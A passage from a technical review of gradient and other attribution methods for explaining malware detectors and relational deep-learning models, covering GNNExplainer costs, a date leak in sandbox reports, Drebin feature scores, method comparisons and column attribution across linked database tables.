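GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, took 413 seconds and left 70.24 values. Most of the excess comes from the search. With level-by-level search and pruning, a GNNExplainer ranking left 4.47 values, still about three times as many as the gradient ranking did.

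These times are a poor guide to the largest reports in the collection, which have over fifty million nodes. The 60 timed reports cannot have included one that large, because it alone would have raised their average above 800,000 nodes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of nodes, the fastest method would need more than five hours for such a report.

### Why the search costs more than the ranking

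A single backward pass scores every branch and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs of the network, whether the record has 100 nodes or 99,000. The search that follows needs a new run for every value it tries.

Leaf search with the gradient ranking took 19,364 runs per report, so the backward pass was a negligible part of the 65 minutes. Adding a value takes one run and testing it for removal takes at least one more, so an average search probably added several thousand values before the confidence reached the threshold. Yet a single value was enough in all 43 reports on which the greedy leaf search produced results, though these reports were smaller, averaging 38,000 nodes. The gradient ranking must often have put a sufficient value far down the list.

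A better ranking can save more time here than it takes to compute. The Banzhaf ranking uses 200 runs before the search starts, but leaf search with this ranking needed only 11,554 runs and finished 20 minutes sooner.

Level-by-level search helps more than either ranking, because dropping a top-level key such as `network` or `signatures` can remove thousands of values at once. With the gradient ranking, it cut the number of runs by a factor of 7 and the time by a factor of 100.

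The two factors differ because a run takes longer when the network processes more of the record. Dividing the average time by the average number of runs gives 0.003 seconds per run for greedy level-by-level search, 0.014 for the gradient ranking and 0.17 for the Banzhaf ranking. Greedy search starts with an almost empty record and tries one branch at a time, so most of its 170,459 runs probably process very little data. The Banzhaf estimate also requires computation outside the network. For an average report, its 200 random versions require about 20 million decisions to keep or drop a node and as many score updates.

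These ratios are rough, because a few large reports can dominate the average time. But they show that the number of model runs is a poor measure of computing time when records and their parts differ so much in size.

### The date that separated malware from clean files

The short explanations exposed a fault in the data. They usually contained a single value, such as this one:

```
{"info": {"machine": {"started_on": "2019-07-18 18:41:34"}}}
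```

The malware and the clean files came from different periods, so the network could tell them apart by the date the sandbox ran them. HMIL networks encode strings with many different values by their three-character pieces, and a piece like "7-1" is enough to separate the middle of July from its first days. A classifier that relies on the date could score well on test reports from the same collection and fail on new files.

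Pevný and colleagues normalised all the time-related fields and retrained the network. They write that the retrained network gave meaningful explanations, but they show none of them and don't report how its accuracy changed.

Normalising all the time fields was important because more than one of them could be sufficient on its own. In two clean files, the explanation was `shutdown_on`, the time at which the machine shut down. Removing only `started_on` would have left the network with nearly the same information in `shutdown_on`.

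The length of the explanation also mattered. For one of these clean files, GNNExplainer's explanation included the shutdown time too, but an analyst could easily have overlooked it among several file hashes, a domain name, an IP address and many other values.

This is good evidence that attribution can help with debugging, but it is only one case. Nobody looked for the fault without explanations, so we don't know whether a simpler check would have found it. Comparing each field's values between the two classes, for example, would probably have exposed the dates. Pevný and colleagues had already noticed that file names in the reports contained the correct class, and replaced those names before training. The two examples with the shutdown time come from the Banzhaf ranking, so they support short explanations in general more than the gradient in particular.

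Similar leaks occur in other collections of sandbox reports. *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022) warns that some keys in its full reports can reveal the label, for instance because they contain results from YARA, a tool that detects known malware by matching patterns. Its publishers therefore also released reduced reports with only two keys. This removes the known leaks before training, but explanations can also reveal leaks that nobody suspected.

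### Scores for features the file does not have

In the test on Cuckoo reports, every score belonged to a branch in the report. Many malware detectors describe each file by a fixed list of yes-or-no features, so the gradient also scores features that are absent from the file.

*Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) describes Drebin, a malware detector that extracts strings from Android apps, such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. Each string that occurs in the training data becomes one feature, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. The class score is a weighted sum of these features, and Drebin flags the app as malware if the score is zero or higher. There are more than a million features, and any one app contains only a small fraction of them.

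Suppose there were only three features, with invented weights:

$$S = 1.2\,x_{\text{texts}} - 0.5\,x_{\text{launcher}} + 2\,x_{\text{bookmarks}} - 0.4$$

An app requests permission to send text messages and has a launcher entry, which lets the user open it from the phone's menu. It does not request permission to read the browser's bookmarks. Its score is $1.2 - 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.3$, so the detector flags it. The table's shares of apps with each feature come from the frequencies that Melis and colleagues report for 126,944 apps.

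| Feature | In this app | Share of all apps | Absolute gradient | Gradient times input | Gradient times difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send text messages | Yes | 5% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.14 |
| Launcher entry | Yes | 96% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| Read bookmarks | No | 1% | 2 | 0 | −0.02 |

The absolute gradient shows which feature would change the score most if it switched between 0 and 1. Adding the bookmark permission would raise the score from 0.3 to 2.3, while removing the permission to send texts would lower it to −0.9. For a weighted sum, these estimates are exact, so the ranking is correct. But the ranking explains poorly why the detector flagged this app, because its top feature is a permission the app doesn't have.

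Gradient times input is better suited to that question. It shows how much each feature adds to the score compared with an app that has none of the features, so absent features get zero. It can't show what would happen if the app gained a feature.

The last column compares the app with the average app. The launcher entry almost disappears because nearly every app has one, and the permission to send texts stands out even more.

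For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so ranking features by absolute gradient gives the same list for every app. Drebin's explanations avoid this by listing only the features an app contains, in order of absolute weight, which is the same as ranking them by the size of gradient times input. Melis and colleagues extended this approach to nonlinear detectors because they found that absolute gradients often picked out many features the app didn't have. In a nonlinear detector, the derivative for an absent feature also only estimates how much the output would change if the feature went from 0 to 1, as it does for a swap of DNA letters.

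When the linear detector wrongly flagged a harmless app, the permission to send text messages had the largest share of the total relevance, at 27 per cent. About 54 per cent of the malware requests this permission, compared with 3 per cent of the harmless apps, which explains the false alarm. For a malicious app from the SMSWatcher family, 29 per cent of the relevance went to the names of three of its components. These names occur in only 0.04 per cent of the malware, or about two apps, so the detector had partly memorised the family.

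Integrated gradients also gives absent features a score of zero if the baseline is all zeros. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) used this baseline for Drebin's features in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*.

### An early comparison on four security systems

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared plain gradients with five other methods. The networks they explained had only four to six layers, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies of security systems have covered as many criteria. They rebuilt four systems:

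- Drebin+ uses Drebin's features in a network with two hidden layers, trained and tested on 129,013 Android apps.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF documents from 135 features.
- DAMD reads the instructions of an Android app as one long sequence, which can have more than 500,000 steps.
- VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in snippets of C and C++ code, each 50 tokens long.

The comparison included gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LEMNA. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, and LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models to altered inputs.

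Warnecke and colleagues measured accuracy by removing the top-ranked features one after another and recording the score of the original class. They summarised each resulting curve by the area under it. A smaller area means the score fell faster, so the ranking was better. The last two columns of the table give the overlap between the top ten features in repeated runs on Drebin+ and the time per explanation on DAMD.

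| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Overlap, Drebin+ | Seconds, DAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.26 | 4.5 |
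| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.42 | 690 |

The plain gradient was almost as accurate as integrated gradients on the two systems with yes-or-no features, but much worse on the two that read sequences. Saturation could explain this gap. The sequence-reading systems also represent tokens by embeddings, so the choice of reduction may have contributed, as it did when Bastings and colleagues tested BERT.

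The removal test can't show whether scores for absent features are accurate. On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, removing a feature means setting it to 0, which changes nothing if it is already 0. A method that ranks absent features first would do badly, even if adding those features would have changed the model's output most. Yet the plain gradient did as well as LRP, which for networks like these is close to gradient times input. Either absent features rarely reached the top of the plain gradient's rankings, or the program scored only the features that were present.

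Warnecke and colleagues also measured sparsity, meaning how many features get a score near zero. Analysts can look at only a few features at a time, so sparse explanations are more useful to them. The three methods that use the network's internals were the sparsest and averaged sparsity scores of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.77 for LIME, 0.76 for SHAP and 0.61 for LEMNA.

Another criterion was whether a method gives a usable explanation for every input. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA often failed on harmless apps because they switch features off at random and need some of the altered versions to change class. Removing a few features can make malware look harmless, but removing features rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. For about two thirds of the apps in Drebin+, too few altered versions changed class, and SHAP gave every feature of one harmless app a score of zero.

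A classifier can label an app harmless largely because of features the app lacks, and switching features off can't show that. A missing feature can also be evidence of malware. In the Mimicus+ data, 98.4 per cent of the harmless PDFs contain fonts, compared with 20.8 per cent of the malicious ones. With equal numbers of both, a PDF without fonts is malicious about 98 per cent of the time. Gradient times input gives the missing fonts a score of zero. A method that instead uses the difference from the average document, about −0.6 here, could give them a high score. For Android, where most features are rare, that difference would be close to zero for most absent features.

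The perfect overlap for gradients, integrated gradients and LRP only means that they involve no random sampling. Their scores could still be wrong, and retraining the network could change them. None of the six methods was robust against an attacker who alters a file to distort its explanation. Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and LRP overall.

They also report that all four systems relied on features unrelated to security. Mimicus+ used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. Drebin+ identified harmless apps partly by the combination of touchscreen, launcher entry and internet permission, all of which are common in malware too. Explanations showed the researchers these features, as with the dates in the Cuckoo reports, but here the paper does not describe retraining the systems without them.

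### Follow-ups

*SoK* (2022) tested explanation methods on three security applications and again found integrated gradients effective. It also found that explanations were often hard to act on, a problem that a removal test can't measure.

Work from 2026 has concentrated on SHAP and LIME. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, examine conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features according to how features occur together in real files. They prove that it can give credit to a feature the detector never uses. Suppose a detector's output depends only on how random a file's bytes look, and averages 0.2 over all files. Among files with the same value of some other feature, the average is 0.8. In this two-feature case, the unused feature gets half the difference:

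$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.3$$

The derivative with respect to the unused feature is zero, so the absolute gradient would correctly give it a saliency of zero. This would matter to an analyst checking whether a detector depends on a suspicious feature such as a date.

A second proof shows that if a detector uses one feature and the data contain $m - 1$ others with exactly the same information, conditional SHAP gives each of the $m$ features $1/m$ of the credit. To test this, Mohseni and colleagues duplicated 20 features in a malware dataset. The originals lost 49.5 per cent of their SHAP credit, close to the predicted 50 per cent.

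The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. Mohseni and colleagues say that the detector stayed fixed, but they also describe how the copies enter the splits of its decision trees, which suggests that they retrained it with the copies. If so, the detector did use some copies, and those deserved credit. A neural network trained on duplicated columns could divide its gradients among them in a similar way. They did not test gradients, and their detectors were tree ensembles, which have no useful derivative.

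*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies two of the older tests to network attack detectors. Its accuracy test replaces top features with their average values instead of zeros, so it can also register the absence of a common feature. In its repeatability test, LIME returned the same top features every time on two of the four datasets, which suggests the instability Warnecke and colleagues found depends on the data and settings. Gradient methods were again faster than methods that alter the input.

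*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) looks for faults like the date leak without attribution. It uses TRUSTEE, a program that approximates a whole malware classifier with a readable decision tree. The paper argues that scores from tools such as SHAP and LIME vary too much with sampling, small input changes and the model's starting weights. Plain gradients avoid only the sampling problem. A tree that splits on the date near its root would expose the leak without explanations of individual files. Because the tree is an approximation, though, it might miss rules that affect only a few files.

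## Linked database tables: why recent studies avoid gradients

Each device record or malware report is a single tree, but a shop's database spreads the facts about one customer across several tables, and some of those facts also concern other customers. Recent networks can predict directly from these tables, and their users often want to know which columns the predictions depend on. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compared four ways to identify those columns. They left out gradients, arguing that categories, timestamps and text are not real-valued inputs that can be differentiated.

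### Turning tables into a graph

Suppose a shop wants to predict whether a customer will stop buying. Its `customers` table has one row per customer, its `orders` table has a date and an amount for each order, and its `products` table has a category and a price for each product. Every row has a primary key, such as a customer number, that identifies it. Each order also contains the keys of its customer and product. These are called foreign keys, and they link the order to rows in the other two tables.

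*Relational Deep Learning* (2023) proposed treating such a database as a graph, with a node for every row and an edge for every link between keys. *RelBench* (2024) provides databases and prediction tasks for testing this approach. Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues (2025), in *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, describe the computation, which for the shop would run as follows:

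1. A separate encoder for each column turns every cell into a vector. Another layer combines the vectors of a row into one.
2. In the first graph layer, each order receives the vector of its product.
3. In the second, the customer receives the vectors of all her orders, merged by an aggregation such as the mean. The network aggregates each type of link separately.
4. A final network turns the customer's vector into a class score.

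The program uses only rows that existed at the time of the prediction, so that the network can't see the future.

### From cells to columns

One backward pass gives derivatives for every encoded cell within reach of the customer. As with tokens, a reduction turns each cell's derivatives into one number. A column score then needs a second rule for combining the rows. Take a customer with four orders and these invented derivatives, all per standard deviation:

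| | `customers.age` | `orders.amount` | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.3 | 0.2 | Age |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.3 | 0.6 | Amount |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.3 | 0.15 | Age |

The first rule gives the effect of raising all four amounts together. The second gives the largest possible effect when each amount can rise or fall independently, so it favours tables with many linked rows.

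The best rule also depends on how the network combines rows. If it averages a customer's orders, each of the $n$ orders gets only $1/n$ of the slope, and summing over the rows restores the full slope. If it adds the orders up, the sum over the rows grows with $n$.

A score for the whole database requires a third step, averaging over customers. If larger orders raise the class score for half the customers and lower it equally for the rest, the signed average is zero. Deeper networks also use other customers' orders of the same products, so the same column can appear at different distances from the customer. Kumo's *Explainability*, the documentation of a commercial relational model, treats the column at each distance as a separate feature.

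### Keys and the number of linked rows

Derivatives with respect to keys aren't meaningful. Changing an order's customer number from 1042 to 1043 moves the order to a different person, and there is no customer 1042.1 in between. Rissaki and colleagues therefore leave keys out of the encoded features, and Levi-Yosefi and colleagues leave them out of the column scores.

A prediction may depend only on the links between records. Rissaki and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a record has at least three linked records in another table, whatever those records contain. Their method correctly identified one link as important and no columns. They got the same result with a clinical trials database after changing the label to whether a trial had more than one sponsor.

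Cell gradients would miss a pattern that depends only on the number of linked rows. If a network adds 1 to the score for every order, the derivative of the score with respect to every cell is zero. A trained network's derivatives are rarely exactly zero, so a ranking of columns would still put one first, even if the network were mostly counting orders. Differentiating with respect to the links would reveal the pattern in this simple case, but, as with chemical bonds, the effect of slightly weakening a link can differ from the effect of removing it.

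### Learned column masks

Rissaki and colleagues look for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the network's predictions. They adapt the learned masks used on graphs by giving each column one adjustable number $m$ between 0 and 1, which applies to all its rows. The network then receives

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1 - m)\,u$$

where $x$ is the encoded cell and $u$ is the encoded value of the same column in a randomly chosen row. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, with a penalty on their sum, as in GNNExplainer. The columns whose masks end at 0.1 or higher form the explanation. A similar mask on each type of link finds the important joins between tables.

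The method kept about 10 per cent of the 110 non-key columns in the clinical trials data. The researchers also planted a leak by adding a table of reviewers' ratings that revealed the outcome. The mask for the rating column went to about 1, and all the others went to about 0.

As a further check, they retrained networks on only the data the masks had selected. On nine of ten classification tasks, the ROC-AUC changed by less than 4.2 points out of 100. On the tenth, a Formula 1 task, it fell from 76.5 to 67.3. The selected data are therefore usually enough to train a new network, but this doesn't show that the original network relied on them.

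### Four methods on eight tasks

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared these masks with three methods that remove columns:

- Column removal replaces one column with its mean, or with its most frequent value if it is categorical. The score is the average absolute change in the predictions.
- Monte Carlo Shapley estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the columns.
- Kernel SHAP estimates the same Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to 3,000 sampled subsets of columns.

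They write that, to their knowledge, masks are the only explanation method made specifically for deep learning on relational data. At least one other approach exists, in *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning*, but it builds a new kind of network instead of explaining an existing one.

The tests used four databases with two tasks each:

| Database | Tables | Columns, with keys | Rows | Classification task | Regression task |
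|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 15 | 140 | 5.5 million | Will the trial achieve its primary outcome? | Patients with severe adverse events |
| Physics papers | 6 | 21 | 2 million | Will the paper be cited within 6 months? | Papers an author publishes in 6 months |
| Formula 1 | 9 | 67 | 98,000 | Will the driver fail to finish a race within a month? | Average finishing position over 2 months |
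| Social events | 5 | 128 | 41.3 million | Will the user attend another event? | Events the user accepts in 7 days |

For each task, the researchers explained two networks. One was heterogeneous GraphSAGE, a graph neural network like the one described for the shop, and the other was a Relational Graph Transformer, which uses attention on the same graph.

Agreement between the methods depended more on the type of task than on the network. In regression, column removal and the two Shapley estimates ranked the columns very similarly, while masks often differed. In classification, all the methods agreed much less. When the transformer predicted finishing positions, every method gave its highest score to the driver's earlier finishing positions.

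The paper shows most of its agreement scores as colours in a chart. They range from 0 to 1, but the value expected by chance depends on how much of the ranking the comparison covers. Ignoring ties, if it covers a share $p$ of the columns, the paper's formula gives two random rankings an expected similarity of about

$$p - \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Random rankings would be expected to score 0.05 for the top 5 per cent of columns and 0.67 for the full ranking. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues report that agreement in regression grows as the comparison covers more columns, but some of this growth would occur even with random rankings. This does not affect the contrast between regression and classification when the comparisons cover the same share of columns. One of the few printed scores, 0.68 between masks and Kernel SHAP for the top 20 per cent of columns, is classed as a disagreement in the paper, although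 random rankings would score only about 0.19.

Column removal was also the fastest method. Its median speed was 9.3 times that of Kernel SHAP, which was 37 times as fast as Monte Carlo sampling. The researchers conclude that column removal can often replace Shapley values.

This advice is sensible, but the agreement is weak evidence that the rankings are right. Column removal measures a column's effect when all the others are present, which is one of the terms that a Shapley value averages. All three methods also replace columns with the same values. The test of whether the top columns are necessary and sufficient uses these values too, which puts masks at a disadvantage because they are learned with random replacements. None of the tasks has a planted answer to check the rankings against.

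The paper doesn't establish why classification produces less agreement. One possible cause is that the paper measures changes in the predicted probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1. When columns are redundant, removing one then barely changes the probability, while a Shapley value also counts the cases in which the others are already missing. Repeating the comparison with class scores instead of probabilities would test this.

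### Are categories, dates and text differentiable?

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues say they exclude gradients because categories, timestamps and text "do not belong to a real-valued differentiable space". This is true of the values stored in the database, but the network computes with encoded values, which are differentiable. The paper's own mask method depends on this, since it trains the masks by backpropagating through the encoded cells.

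For categorical columns, the derivative can only approximate the effect of swapping one category for another. Text columns in these tests enter the network as embeddings from a pretrained language model, so a derivative with respect to the embedding can score the whole text but not its individual words.

Dates are the easiest values to take gradients for, because a day or a second is a natural small step. But an order's date also determines whether the order is in the graph. Moving an order past the prediction time removes it, and the derivative of the encoded date doesn't capture this removal.

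Gradients can be computed for linked tables, but the scores have the same problems with units and reductions as in single tables and text. Each column has its own encoder, so the scale of its embedding is arbitrary, as it is for a branch in a JSON record. This makes absolute gradients hard to compare between columns.

The mask formula suggests a gradient score without this flaw. With all masks at 1, the derivative of the class score with respect to one column's mask is

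$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial m} = \sum_{r} g_r \cdot (x_r - u_r)$$

where $r$ runs over the rows of the column and $g_r$ is the gradient for the encoded cell. This is the gradient times the difference from a baseline, added up over the rows. It estimates how much the score would fall if the replacement values took over the column. It would therefore have been natural to compare it with column removal, though it would still be zero in a flat region.

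The practical reasons to avoid gradients are stronger than the mathematical ones. Column removal measures the effect that this formula only estimates, and it needs one extra run per column, or about 110 for the clinical trials. That number is manageable for scoring columns, but removing single cells can take thousands of runs for one customer's orders and products, while a backward pass scores all the cells at once.

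### Databases that could not exist

Removing columns also has a drawback. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) point out in *RelShap* that altering one value at a time can break a database's constraints. In their example, a loan applicant's age determines their recorded life stage, such as "middle" or "older". Database researchers call this a functional dependency.

The applicant is 35 and was refused a loan. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by keeping some of his feature values and filling in the rest from other applicants. If it keeps his age and takes the rest from a 63-year-old, the result is a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". The explanation includes the model's output for this impossible person, and life stage ranks as the most important feature, with a score of 0.2299.

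RelShap allows only combinations that satisfy the constraints. Once age is fixed at 35, life stage must be "middle". In this example, life stage therefore adds nothing, so its score drops to zero and age becomes the top feature. Lee and colleagues report that in controlled tests with a known answer, RelShap found the dominant feature, while Kernel SHAP and two methods designed to respect correlations did not.

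A column can get a score of zero even if the model uses it. If the model's rules use life stage and ignore age, RelShap still moves the credit to age, because life stage can be inferred from age. This may mislead someone who wants to know which column the model uses. Some dependencies can arise by chance. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so a stricter version of RelShap also infers his employment and total transactions from his age. A column with a different value in every row would determine all the others. Users can inspect the constraints and choose which ones RelShap applies.

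An infinitesimal change partly avoids the problem. Raising the applicant's age from 35 to 35.001 leaves him in the same life stage, so the derivative for age never involves a 35-year-old marked "older". But the derivative for life stage describes a move towards "older" while age stays fixed, although the step is too small to make the record visibly impossible.

With numbers, the problem can be harder to notice. Suppose the shop also stores each customer's total spending, $T$, which must equal the sum of her order amounts $a_j$. Consider the score

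$$S = 3T - 2\sum_j a_j$$

Suppose a network's score is $3T - 2S$, where $T$ is the stored total and $S$ is the sum of the individual orders. In every valid database $S = T$, so the score equals $T$. Raising one order by a dollar also raises the total by a dollar, so the score rises by $3 - 2 = 1$. But the derivatives are 3 for the total and −2 for the order, because each holds the other value fixed. Another network could compute $T$ directly and make identical predictions on every valid database, with derivatives of 1 and 0.

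A small step therefore stays close to a real database but can still go in an impossible direction, just as the derivatives for DNA letters can point off the surface of valid sequences. If the constraint is known, adding the derivatives of values that must change together gives the right answer.

### Gradient scores in a deployed product

Kumo, a company that sells relational models, does use gradients. Its platform trains a graph neural network for each task. According to Kumo's documentation, the software explains a prediction by differentiating an output, such as the class score, with respect to the encoded inputs. It then maps the gradients back to individual cells and normalises them. The documentation doesn't say how the software combines the gradients for each cell into a single score.

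To score a whole column, Kumo groups records by their values in that column and measures how much the average prediction varies between the groups, instead of using gradients. A column can score highly merely because it correlates with one the network uses. Kumo uses gradients for cells, where their speed helps most, and so avoids having to add them up into column scores.

The company's other model, KumoRFM, is a foundation model for databases. Like TabPFN, it reads labelled examples together with the customer's data and needs no further training. There is less evidence about how it produces explanations. Kumo says on a marketing page that the model provides "local gradient saliency", but *KumoRFM-2* (Hudovernik, López and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system, has only one sentence on explanations and names no method. The labelled examples also affect the prediction, so scores for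 the customer's own cells can't fully explain it. The software returns separate scores for the examples.

Kumo's documentation gives cells scores from 0 to 1 and labels anything from 0.30 up a "critical influence". In its example, the model predicts that an order from 2018 won't be returned. The date scores 1.0, the price 0.291 and the sales channel 0.222. The documentation labels the last two "moderate", although its scale puts both in the "strong" band. If the software always scales the largest score to 1, every explanation will contain a "critical" value, even when no cell has much effect.

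The date's high score is also hard to interpret. In the same example, 2 per cent of orders less than two months old are returned, and none of the older ones are. Adding a day to the age of an order more than 18 months old should therefore barely change the prediction, so the slope for the date should be close to zero. If the score is a normalised gradient, 1.0 may only mean that the other slopes are even smaller. Changing the date to last week would be a better test of whether the order's age matters.

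The newer guidance is more cautious. NVIDIA's *Understand Explanations* advises against labels like "critical" unless someone has validated the thresholds, and describes the scores as associations, not causes. According to NVIDIA's *Prediction Explainability*, each request is limited to one customer or other entity, so ranking columns with these scores is slow. None of this documentation reports testing the scores against planted answers or the effect of removing columns.
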